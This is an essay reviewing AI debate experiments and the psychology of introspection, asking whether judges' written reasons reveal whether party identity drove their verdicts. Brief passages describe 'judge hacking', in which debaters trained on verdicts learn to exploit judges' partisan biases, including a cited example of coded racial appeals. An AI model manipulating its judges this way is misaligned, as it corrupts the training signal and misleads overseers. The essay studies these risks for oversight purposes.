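# Coding judges' stated reasons to infer what drove a debate verdict

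## What a debate verdict is and what can drive it

In AI debate, a procedure for supervising AI systems, two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which wins. That decision is the verdict, and experimenters often ask for a confidence rating with it. On political and moral questions, a judge may pick a side because of its arguments or because the judge's own party or social group supports it, and the verdict doesn't show which. To learn more, researchers can ask judges for their reasons and sort the answers into categories, a step called coding. Psychologists have long disputed whether reasons gathered this way reveal what actually influenced a person, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

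### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can still follow this and decide. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, agents that train by playing against each other should tend towards honesty, even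 on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

In this original version the agents choose their own answers and may agree. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, instead assigned each debater an answer and let the judge speak to the debaters between turns. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, used much the same format for disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 human judges held mainstream views of the disease and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy in each round. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 both before and after the debate. After the debate they also gave a written justification, a free-text explanation of their verdict.

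Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates an AI's output and no opponent points out its flaws.

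### Why overseers want to know what moved the judge

An overseer with an answer key can evaluate debate fairly well without asking about judges' reasons, by counting how often the verdicts are right. But developers need debate most where they have no key. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, argues that if another source of truth existed, developers would train on it directly. Debate is for questions without such a source, many of which involve values.

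Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied debate starting from 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. Neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to consult, so nobody can compute a judge's accuracy on these questions. The researchers argued that the setting still matters for safety because poor training signals there could strengthen bias or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

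Training debaters on verdicts reinforces whatever the winner did. Suppose a judge leans towards any position that sounds like the judge's own party. A debater that happens to drop a partisan hint then wins a little more often, and training makes the hints more frequent. The 2026 paper by Carro's group calls this kind of exploitation of a judge's weaknesses "judge hacking". Irving and Askell give a worse example, in which a model learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because that convinces more people. An overseer who saw only a list of winners would think such debaters were simply persuasive.

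Even without an answer key, an overseer may know that some factors should not affect a verdict. Irving and Askell cite a hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent out about 5,000 résumés and randomly varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not have decided it. Similarly, in a political debate, an overseer who has no idea whether a policy is right can still want to know whether the judge would have ruled the other way if the parties had swapped positions.

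### A debate on the minimum wage

An invented case will serve from here on. A state is considering a bill to raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Debater A argues for leaving the wage at $12 and debater B argues for the raise. The judge, Dale, is a strong Republican, and he knows that Democrats wrote the bill and that his own party opposes it. He rules for A with a confidence of 80 out of 100, and he writes:

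> Debater A showed that restaurants cut their workers' hours after the last increase. A worker and an employer should be free to settle a wage between themselves. And I don't trust the Democrats behind this bill, who have never cared about towns like mine.

(A Democrat who ruled for B and distrusted Republicans would do equally well. Dale is a Republican because some of the best evidence on this particular issue concerns Republicans.)

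A stated reason is anything a judge says or writes to explain the verdict, whether or not it had any effect, so everything Dale wrote counts. A substantive consideration is about the question itself, like his remark about restaurant hours. Substantive considerations include evidence, the quality of an argument, and any value that bears on the answer, so his remark about freedom is one too. An identity consideration is about who holds a position or gains from it, relative to the judge's own political or social group, like his remark about Democrats.

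A driver is a factor without which the verdict would have been different, or at least less likely. It need not be a reason. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective puzzles. They found that rhetorical devices such as padding and jargon, taken together, shifted verdicts towards the side that used them. Speaking order also affected verdicts, though judges do not normally give it as a reason for their decision.

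### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why Dale ruled for A could mean at least three things, and it is surprisingly easy to slide between them:

- What did Dale think about while he read the debate?
- What does Dale believe justifies his verdict?
- What made the difference between a verdict for A and a verdict for B?

Philosophers draw closely related distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person who acts, and reasons that merely explain what happened. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the minister is corrupt and is motivated by the benefit to her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The example could be extended so that she has read every report on child obesity and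 sincerely believes that obesity justifies the tax, but would still not have introduced it if her husband had no such company.

The encyclopedia also gives an everyday example, which derives from an argument of Donald Davidson's. A person has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may recognise both and act on only one. So someone can have a reason in mind, and accept it as a good one, without acting for that reason. "Driver" is a wider term than "motivating reason" as this literature uses it, since a motivating reason is a consideration the person acts in light of, and a driver can affect what the person does without their noticing it.

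### What it means to say that party drove a verdict

To say that party drove a verdict is to make a claim about a case that did not happen, in which the arguments stayed the same and the parties changed sides. For judges of a given kind, the size of the effect is

D = P(verdict for A, when the judge's own party backs A) − P(verdict for A, when the other party backs A)

where P stands for probability. Imagine 200 judges much like Dale. All of them read the same transcript, but an experimenter tells a random half that Republicans back A's position and Democrats back B's, and tells the other half the reverse. Say that 80 of the first 100 rule for A, and 55 of the second 100 do. Then D is 0.80 − 0.55, or 0.25. If party made no difference, D would be zero apart from chance. A judge who always sided with the party would have a D of 1.

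D describes a group of judges, and Dale judges the debate only once, but we can still use D to put a range on how likely it is that party decided his verdict. Ignoring chance variation between the two halves, at least 25 of the 80 judges who ruled for A with their own party behind it would have ruled for B after the swap, because the count for A fell to 55. At most 45 would have, because only 45 judges in the other half ruled for B. If all we know about Dale is that he was among the 80, the chance that his verdict depended on party is between 31 and 56 percent. It is 31 percent if no judge ever reacts against his own party.

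Liu and colleagues measured the effect of style the same way, giving a rhetorical device to A in some debates and to B in others. They reported a shift of 8.6 percentage points, which is half the gap between the two arrangements, so it would be about 17 points on the scale of D.

This definition has two complications. First, D doesn't specify how party affected the verdict. Dale may simply want his side to win. He may also treat his party's opposition as a clue, because he thinks it has usually been right about towns like his, or he may read B's speeches less carefully once he knows who agrees with B. Party is a driver in all of these cases, though the last two look less like blind loyalty. Second, a verdict may have more support than it needs. If the figures on restaurant hours and his party's position would each have been enough for Dale, removing only one wouldn't change his verdict. Strictly,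 neither counts as a driver, and an experimenter would have to remove both to change the verdict.

### Dale's reasons, one at a time

In the restaurant hours example, A's figures drove the verdict if Dale would have ruled for B without them. Since he also thinks they support the verdict, they would then be both driver and justification. If he instead settled on A when he first saw the question and picked up the figures later because they were handy, they only justify the verdict. In a mixed case, which may be common, Dale believed A's figures and doubted B's because of who stood behind each side. Then both the figures and the party made a difference, and what he wrote is accurate but omits the party's influence.

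A judge who cites evidence may have been persuaded by it, since information does change people's views on the minimum wage. Alexander Coppock's *Online Appendix for: The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* tabulates an experiment in which material in favour of a higher minimum wage increased support for raising it. Roughly three quarters of that increase remained when the same people answered again later.

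Dale's stated distrust of Democrats may have driven his verdict, in which case he might have ruled for B if the parties had been swapped. But people also complain about the other side after making up their minds on other grounds. If Dale would have ruled for A whoever wrote the bill, his distrust didn't drive the verdict. He might even defend the distrust as a fair point, because a sponsor's record is some guide to whether a bill will do what its sponsors promise. In that case, it could have both driven his verdict and, in his view, justified it.

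### Why values are the hard case

The remaining consideration is the freedom to settle a wage. Two judges can agree about every effect of the bill and still rule differently because one gives more weight to that freedom and the other to the incomes of the low-paid. Irving and Askell cite work by Graham and colleagues that traces political differences to differences in how people weigh such values, and they expect some moral disagreement to remain however much people reflect. A value of this kind is a proper ground for a verdict, and an overseer who discarded every verdict that rested on one would lose much of what human judges are there to supply.

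Freedom from state interference is also what people expect a Republican to talk about, so Dale would use the same words whether he held it as a principle or was signaling his party identity. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could distinguish these motives because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on a number of issues, including the minimum wage. They could therefore truthfully tell people that he was on either side. One group answered the policy questions with no mention of Trump, while another first read, for instance, that he supported a minimum wage of over $10 (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*). If self-described conservatives had based their opinions on conservative principles, they should have been hard to move in a liberal direction, but they were among the most likely to follow Trump either way. Barber and Pope concluded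 that group loyalty was a stronger force than ideological principle.

That looks bad for Dale's principle, but a follow-up makes the picture less simple. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Weeks later they asked for positions on those issues, scoring support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Hearing that Trump took the liberal side moved Republicans who did not care about the issue by 0.32, and those who cared very much by only 0.22. So caring about an issue gave some protection. When Trump took the conservative side, however, the Republicans who cared most moved furthest, by 0.18 in the conservative direction against 0.06 for those who did not care. Put the two results together and the distance between the liberal cue and the conservative one is about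 the same for both groups, 0.40 and 0.38. Strong feeling about an issue changed which cues people followed more than it changed how far the leader could move them overall. (Barber and Pope admit that they cannot separate the pull of the party from the pull of Trump himself.)

Ideally, one would test Dale's verdict in two ways. The first test keeps the bill and swaps the parties, as before. The second keeps the parties and changes the bill so that the objection about freedom no longer applies, for example by letting any worker and employer opt out of the minimum by agreement. The value was a driver if his verdict changes with the bill and a badge if it changes with the parties, though it may change with both to some degree.

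Even this would not show where the value came from. Dale may have learned it from twenty years of Republican speeches, and relabelling one bill for one debate would not change that. Because he applies the value no matter who wrote the bill, it still counts under the definitions here as a substantive consideration, and as a driver if his verdict depends on it. Some overseers might prefer to call it party loyalty acquired over time. No experiment on a single verdict could prove them wrong, but by that standard very few of anyone's political values would count as their own.

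## The reasons on record from AI debate experiments

Dale is fictional, but judges in real AI debates have written hundreds of justifications. Researchers have made little use of them, since most of their experiments use questions with known answers.

### What judges put on record

Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions on COVID-19 claims. Judges wrote a justification at the end of every session, so there should be close to 900 justifications. After each of the three rounds, judges also wrote a comment of at least 50 characters interpreting or criticizing what the AI had just argued. These comments have an advantage over the justifications because judges wrote them before the final verdict, when they had less to defend.

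The researchers wanted the free text in order to capture "reasoning patterns and belief updates", but they mainly report accuracy and confidence. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0. The drop in consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views, from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. Sceptical judges improved under both procedures, and their extra gain from debate could be due to chance. AI judges with personas modelled on the participants did better than the human judges, reaching 78.5 percent after debate, as Rahman and colleagues also found. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain an analysis of what the human judges wrote. The researchers have put their data online, so if the justifications are among the files, someone else could code them.

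Asking judges for their reasons would be worthwhile, because some of the verdicts are puzzling without them. In 225 of the consultancies, the consultant happened to argue for the answer that the judge already favoured, and nobody argued for the other side. Yet the published percentages imply that the judge switched answers in about 31 of these sessions, 14 times away from the right answer and 17 times towards it. Perhaps a weak argument made these judges doubt their own view, or perhaps they distrusted the AI and did the opposite of what it recommended. The verdicts are consistent with both explanations, and a sentence or two from each judge might at least suggest which to test.

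Carro and colleagues recorded less about what individual judges thought. Their 507 human judgments concern ten scientific and technical subjects that few lay people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of human organs. Participants picked one of two statements and rated their confidence, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, then picked and rated again. The published procedure doesn't include a step where they wrote down their reasons.

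Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent when the question stayed the same. Consultancy left accuracy at about 50 percent, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73. After debate, 23 of 92 judges switched answers, only 4 of them to the wrong one. After consultancy, 34 of 80 switched, 18 of them to the wrong one. Debate evidently moved judges in a better direction, but no one asked those who switched why they did.

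After reading a debate, 127 of the participants discussed the question in small groups and explained their answers to one another. These text chats lasted three to ten minutes and had a neutral coordinator. Only 13 people changed their answer during the chat, 6 to the right one and 7 to the wrong one. If the researchers kept the chat logs, a coder could look for reasons there too, though people in a chat are usually trying to persuade each other rather than explain how they reached a verdict.

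Carro and colleagues excluded political questions because these often have no agreed right answer. They plan to study such questions separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness. A judge's party has little bearing on questions about 3D-printed organs, so even a full set of written reasons from this experiment would probably contain few identity considerations. COVID-19 is a more promising subject because Americans' views of it divided partly along party lines, and Rahman and colleagues also recorded each judge's political stance.

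### Some justifications in full

Rahman and colleagues print four complete sessions with human judges, two from consultancy and two from debate. All four judges changed their answer.

In one consultancy, a sceptical judge considered the claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the virus. The claim is true according to the answer key, and the judge initially agreed, with a confidence of 75. The consultant argued that it was false, and the judge ended up agreeing with a confidence of 100, writing: "I agree with AI, otherwise the spread of covid would have been worst". A coder who had only this sentence would find deference to the AI and an inference from how far the disease had spread. But in the last round the judge had also commented, "i think the spread of covid was over rated". So the inference seems to rest on a view of the pandemic that the judge already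 held, and that view may have made the judge more receptive to the consultant's argument. As with Dale's remark about freedom, the view is difficult to code because it is a substantive consideration about the disease and also what one would expect a sceptic to think.

In one debate, a sceptical judge had to decide whether men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Debater B argued that they do not, conceding that men may start with higher levels but saying that these fall faster. The judge moved from "false" to "true", explaining that B had tried to shift the focus and had even acknowledged that the claim was true, and that "Debater A wins hands down". This explanation describes the debate fairly and concerns only the arguments, but the claim is false according to the answer key. Codes for substantive reasons therefore cannot be used to measure whether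 a judge got the answer right.

The other debate was about whether most people who recover from the disease make antibodies. A mainstream judge started at "false" with a confidence of 61 and finished at "true" with 85. The judge wrote that A's arguments were convincing and that it makes sense for recovering patients to produce antibodies against future infections. But the judge could presumably have thought of that before the debate, when answering "false". The judge would have written much the same words whether the debate brought this reason to mind or it was a post hoc rationalization, produced after the decision and playing no part in it.

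In the remaining session, a mainstream judge came to accept that eye protection reduces infections, and credited the consultant's "solid evidence and studies". During the rounds, this judge had mentioned masking consistently at work and sometimes wearing eye protection during the pandemic. Those habits might make someone more willing to believe the studies, but the judge did not mention them in the justification.

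None of the four justifications mentions a party or a social group. We can infer very little from this about how often judges mention either, because the researchers picked these sessions to illustrate changes of belief.

In two small pilots at New York University, five people who could not program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from AI debaters or a consultant. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. The researchers dropped the project, mainly because the models were too poor at arguing for wrong answers, but they published seven excerpts from the judges' explanations of their verdicts.

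One judge worked through the code alone and arrived at one of the two outputs. The other six relied at least partly on how the AI behaved. One of them noticed that a debater had ended up arguing for its opponent's answer. Another concluded that a consultant was lying because it would not explain a phrase its argument depended on. A third was unsure but counted similar inflexibility in a consultant's favour, and leaned towards believing it because it kept giving the same evidence however the judge put the question.

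People who can't check a claim often have good reason to examine its source instead. Dale also looks to the source when he distrusts a bill because of who wrote it, but he relies on the sponsors' party, whereas the judges in the pilots relied on what the AI did in front of them. A coder who coded both as "trust in the speaker" would lose the distinction between substantive and identity considerations.

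### Codes for the debaters' arguments

Rahman and colleagues did one coding exercise, on the text that the AI debaters and consultants produced. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how heavily the arguments used each of eleven persuasion strategies, from "none" to "high". The most common strategy was conflicting evidence, meaning facts that contradict the other side. Both models detected it in about two thirds of debates and roughly half of consultancies. Attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare. The two models' ratings agreed moderately well, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.68 depending on the strategy.

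The researchers take this as a sign that direct and logical persuasion was the norm. It is good evidence of what the judges read, but much weaker evidence of what persuaded them. A judge may read ten facts and one story and base the verdict on the story. If both debaters in a session cite conflicting evidence, that strategy cannot explain why one of them won. To find out which strategies affect verdicts, a researcher has to vary them and compare the results, as Liu and colleagues did with padding and jargon.

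The list of eleven strategies came from earlier research on talking people out of conspiracy theories, and none of them is an appeal to party or group loyalty. The closest is "common ground", which covers beliefs or values the speaker shares with the listener. If a debater hinted that people like the judge were on its side, the hint might therefore have been coded as common ground or not coded.

### Judges chosen for their reasoning

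Anyone who codes the COVID-19 justifications will have to account for how Rahman and colleagues chose their judges. They surveyed 650 people and shortlisted 158, partly for clear and consistent answers. Of these, 68 judged consultancies. The researchers then kept 51 of the 68 for the debates, giving priority to thoughtful engagement and "well-articulated reasoning".

That is a sensible way to find good judges. But it means that the researchers selected people partly on the very thing a coder would want to measure. Suppose that 20 of the 68 had written openly about whose side they were on, and that 15 of the 17 people who dropped out of the pool were among them. The share of such judges would then fall from 29 percent in the consultancies to 10 percent in the debates. A coder who compared the two sets of justifications might conclude that debate had turned people's attention to the evidence,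 when in fact nobody had changed. (These numbers are made up, and the real effect could be much smaller.)

Selection of this kind can also make a driver harder to see without removing it, because someone who writes well may be good at finding a respectable reason for a verdict that had another source. The 51 judges completed nearly nine debates each, so the 448 justifications repeat individual habits of expression and carry less information than 448 from different people would. The debate judges were also a selected group who had already practised on consultancies, which may account for some of debate's advantage in accuracy.

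### Explaining judges' mistakes afterwards

An earlier experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, went further in explaining verdicts, but most of the published explanations are the researchers' own. The debaters were mainly people, and they argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, apart from short quotations. Judges were right in 84 percent of these human debates and 74 percent of the human consultancies. The researchers tagged each session that ended in a wrong verdict with one or more causes. They found that the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed in 46 percent of the failed debates, and that the judge had been unable to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52 percent of the failed consultancies.

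Both figures are based on few cases. The accuracy rates imply roughly 25 wrong verdicts in the 154 debates and roughly 25 in the 96 consultancies, so 46 percent is about 11 debates and 52 percent is about 13 consultancies.

Each tag is also a claim about what drove the verdict, and nobody tested these claims by, for example, rerunning a debate with the missing evidence included. The four team members who did the error analysis had all taken part in the debating and judging. Their knowledge of the task must have helped, but some of them may have been explaining their own failures. The team reports no figure for intercoder agreement, which is how often people working separately choose the same tags.

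Some of the tags concern influences that a judge might not want to admit. The team decided that rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in 8 percent of the failed debates (about two), and that the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in 13 percent (about three). They had no tag for group loyalty, and would have had little use for one in debates about old science-fiction stories.

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also explained their verdicts, but only after seeing the correct answer. The researchers asked them why they had been right or wrong, how sound their reasoning had been, and whether any other factors had been important to the decision, partly to help them learn from their mistakes. This timing makes the explanations less useful for finding what drove a verdict, because judges who have just learned they were wrong will look for a mistake, while those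 who were right have little reason to wonder whether they were lucky.

The judges' writing during the debates may be a better record from the same experiment. On each turn, they could send the debaters up to 750 characters of questions and comments, and they stated a probability for each answer. When a judge's probability jumps between two turns, the cause is likely to be something in the intervening speeches or something the judge thought of while reading them. This considerably narrows the search for what drove the verdict, without relying on the judge's own explanation.

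### Ballots in competitive debating

Competitive debate judges were giving reasons for their decisions long before AI debate experiments began. At many American school and college tournaments, the judge fills in a ballot that names the winner and gives a "reason for decision", which the debaters and their coaches read. Judges are generally expected to set their own opinions aside and decide on the arguments they heard, so a judge who wrote that party loyalty had settled the matter would be admitting to bad judging. Ballots that don't mention identity would therefore be only weak evidence that it had no effect. The habit of leaving out such reasons may have carried over into AI debate research, since 12 of the 19 participants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* came from a university debate team.

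Researchers can also ask judges for scores. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set the language model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates. Five raters judged each debate, choosing a winner and giving scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. Scores are easier to compare than free text and can show which qualities go together with winning, but they don't show that those qualities caused the win, because a rater who already prefers one side may score it higher on everything.

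A web search in early December 2026 found no study that codes whether human debate judges cite identity considerations in their reasons, either in AI debate or on competitive ballots. The search would have missed unpublished analyses and may have missed studies described in other terms. The published evidence found so far doesn't show how often judges mention their own party or group when they explain a verdict.

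## Theories of what people can report about their own thinking

Counting how often debate judges mention their own party would help show what drove their verdicts only if judges can tell what influenced them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have disagreed about whether people can do this, and much of the disagreement goes back to one review article and a handful of small experiments.

### Plausible causes in place of real ones

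Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People who are asked why they chose something usually answer easily. But according to Nisbett and Wilson, they answer by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. On this view, their answer is correct only when the plausible explanation happens to match what led to their choice.

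In the best-known experiment, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect. The researchers found the position effect by accident while trying to study the smell of clothes. They suspected that shoppers put off choosing until they have seen the later items, but they did not test this.

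The stockings were identical, so the winning pair cannot have had a finer knit. Arguments in a debate do differ in quality, so a judge who attributes the verdict to the better argument may be right.

A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, shows when reports might be accurate. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive and whether it mentioned excellent grades, spilling coffee on the interviewer's desk or a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. A separate group of "observers" never saw the file and only said how facts like these would influence them.

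For intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. For the other ratings they were close to useless, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The observers were about as accurate as the readers on each rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common theories. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, but few suspect that expecting to meet someone makes them like her more.

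This goes a little too far. Each correlation rests on only five factors, so a figure of 0.11 doesn't rule out fairly accurate reports. Agreement with observers also doesn't show that the readers had nothing else to go on, because a reader could remember her reasoning and an observer could guess the same reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's standard, that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, is fair, but a person whose report fails it may still have had some access to her own thinking.

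Another of their experiments is closer to partisan judging. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group also said the traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the traits seem irritating. Dale could make the same mistake if his distrust of Democrats made debater B's answers sound evasive and he then gave the evasiveness as his reason for distrusting B.

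People can also fail to notice that an argument has changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high school students' views on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the issue in groups where a well-prepared student, working for the researchers, argued against everyone else. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original view, on average they remembered having opposed busing, even though they knew that the researchers would check. None said that the discussion had changed their position. Judges may therefore leave out substantive reasons for a verdict, and an argument may have affected a judge who does not mention it.

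Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it comes readily to mind, seems a plausible cause, and has few plausible alternatives that had no effect. A party label in a debate may well be noticeable enough to meet the first condition. Whether it seems plausible depends on the judge, since many people think party sways other voters but not themselves. The last condition almost certainly fails, because the two debaters spend the whole session giving the judge plausible reasons.

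Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, however, could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different facts. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to the professionals' training in which facts should count. Experienced debate judges have similarly learned to decide on the arguments. If they report that rule as the basis for a verdict, the report is accurate only if they followed it.

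### Reporting what is in attention

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that what people can report depends on what is in memory when they speak. They assumed that whatever someone is attending to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at once. Some of it is stored for longer, and the person may be able to retrieve it later. But we never attend to the steps by which we recognize something familiar or carry out a well-practised routine, so they leave nothing to report. Someone asked about those steps has to infer an answer.

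Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization:

- At Level 1, a person says words that are already in mind in that form. A judge might be repeating "fewer hours" silently and simply say it aloud.
- At Level 2, the person puts into words something held in another form, such as a mental picture of an empty restaurant.
- At Level 3, the person has to process the thoughts further before speaking, for example by selecting only thoughts of a certain kind or by working out a reason.

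They predicted that Level 1 would leave thinking as it was, that Level 2 might slow it down, and that Level 3 could change its course. The experiments they reviewed mostly fit these predictions. In a study by Karpf, 40 people who voiced their thoughts solved about as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took roughly 50 percent longer. Gagné and Smith had people state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and these people solved it in fewer moves. This is called reactivity: the request for reasons changes the thinking under study. A judge who must justify every step might likewise judge more carefully than usual.

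Judges write their justifications after deciding, and these usually belong at Level 3, so even psychologists who defend verbal reports support this kind least. A researcher who wants a memory rather than a theory can ask "What went through your mind as you decided?" instead of "Why did you rule for A?" Ericsson and Simon also warned against questions that name the expected answer. An unprompted remark such as "I saw the Democrats wrote it and stopped reading B so closely" is better evidence than a "yes" to "Did the sponsors' party affect you?", because a judge can say yes without remembering anything.

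Their reply to Nisbett and Wilson was that most of the failed reports came from questions people could not have answered from memory. Some questions came too late, and others could be answered by guessing. In many of the experiments, each participant saw only one version of the materials and so could not remember how they would have reacted to another. Lateness is a weak explanation for the stockings result, because the interviewer asked shoppers for their reasons as soon as they had chosen. The point about versions is strong, but it is also a problem for coding debate verdicts. A judge sees only one version of a debate, and whether party drove the verdict depends on how the judge would have reacted to the other version.

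The two sides even interpret the same data differently. In a 1931 experiment by Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even those reports, because people who had first seen a useless hint credited that one instead. But Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who left it out said the idea had come all at once, so they may not have attended to any intermediate step that they could later remember.

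The theories are closer than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and Ericsson and Simon noted that this nearly matches their own list of what short-term memory holds. Both pairs would expect a judge to be fairly reliable when reporting "I was thinking about restaurant hours" and much less reliable when reporting "restaurant hours are why I ruled for A".

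### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

In the first major reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that no result could count against the theory, because its defenders could take a wrong report as evidence that the person lacked access and dismiss a right one as a lucky guess. The comparison with observers partly answers this, since reports that were consistently more accurate than observers' guesses would count against the theory. However, in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that this comparison is confounded. They also thought that Nisbett and Wilson's data would not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants can infer what answer the researchers expect.

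Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Bellows had averaged over all their readers, which hides any knowledge a reader has of how she differs from the rest. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that when Smith and Miller compared each reader's ratings with her own reports, the correlations were small but statistically significant. Readers who called a factor influential tended to be those who had given higher ratings when it was present. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence that readers had access to the process behind their ratings. But a reader who remembers giving a high rating could infer that something in the file must have raised it, and she would produce the same correlation without that access.

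White (1980) tried to distinguish reports based on memory from those based on general theories by varying how long people waited before reporting. As MacCoun recounts, participants rated how much they liked each of 32 fictitious people and reported how much each piece of information had affected them. Some gave these reports after every rating and others a week later, when their memory of the process should have faded. If the reports come from general theories, the delay should make little difference. White found that the immediate reports were significantly more accurate for three of the traits, and presented this as a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson.

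Sprangers and colleagues (1987) reanalysed White's data in *A Constructive Replication of White's Alleged Refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* and found no evidence that memory of the process had improved the accuracy of people's reports. They also questioned his design, ran their own version with 51 undergraduates, and again found no support for his hypothesis. MacCoun's own experiment, which also used 32 target people and a week's delay, had already produced a similar result. His participants' reports were accurate to a significant degree, but accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, even for people who had thought aloud.

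These results are stronger evidence against White's explanation than against the accuracy of people's reports. Someone who knows from long experience that she dislikes boastful people can give a correct reason for judging one badly without remembering how she made the judgment. That would often be good enough for a coder. But reasons based on self-knowledge can mislead when people are wrong about themselves, as they are likely to be about party influence.

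Philosophers have replied instead that the shoppers answered correctly. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, distinguishes the considerations a person acts on from whatever made those considerations look like good reasons. In one of his examples, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes, falsely, that Arno types faster, and he believes this because of a gender bias he is unaware of. According to Sandis, Frank did act on typing speed, and the bias explains why he thought Arno was faster. Similarly, a shopper may have chosen the right-hand stockings because they seemed smoother, and they may have seemed smoother because of their position.

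*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in *Philosophy*, also defends the shoppers. It argues that sceptics wrongly expect people to observe the causes of a decision process, when introspection concerns the process itself. It adds that sceptics mistakenly equate introspection with reasoning or with looking back.

Both replies may well be right about what introspection is, and they give a good reason not to call every biased judge a liar or a fool. But they defend people's reports by narrowing what those reports are about. Frank's sincere remark about typing leaves out his bias, which is what anyone checking his hiring would most need to know.

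Sandis also holds that the reasons people report usually do influence their choices, since packaging or position works by changing what people believe about the product. Someone could test this for Frank by showing him Maureen's typing scores. If he then hires her, his belief about speed influenced his original choice along with the bias. If he finds another reason to prefer Arno, it did not. Nobody ran the equivalent test on the stocking shoppers, so that experiment cannot show whether the supposed smoothness affected their choices.

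### Three routes to a wrong reason

The dispute suggests three ways a stated reason can fail to identify what drove the verdict. The judge may have no access to what drove it. The judge may substitute a plausible theory, which is confabulation if the judge sincerely believes a false account. Or the judge may know what drove the verdict and conceal it to look fair.

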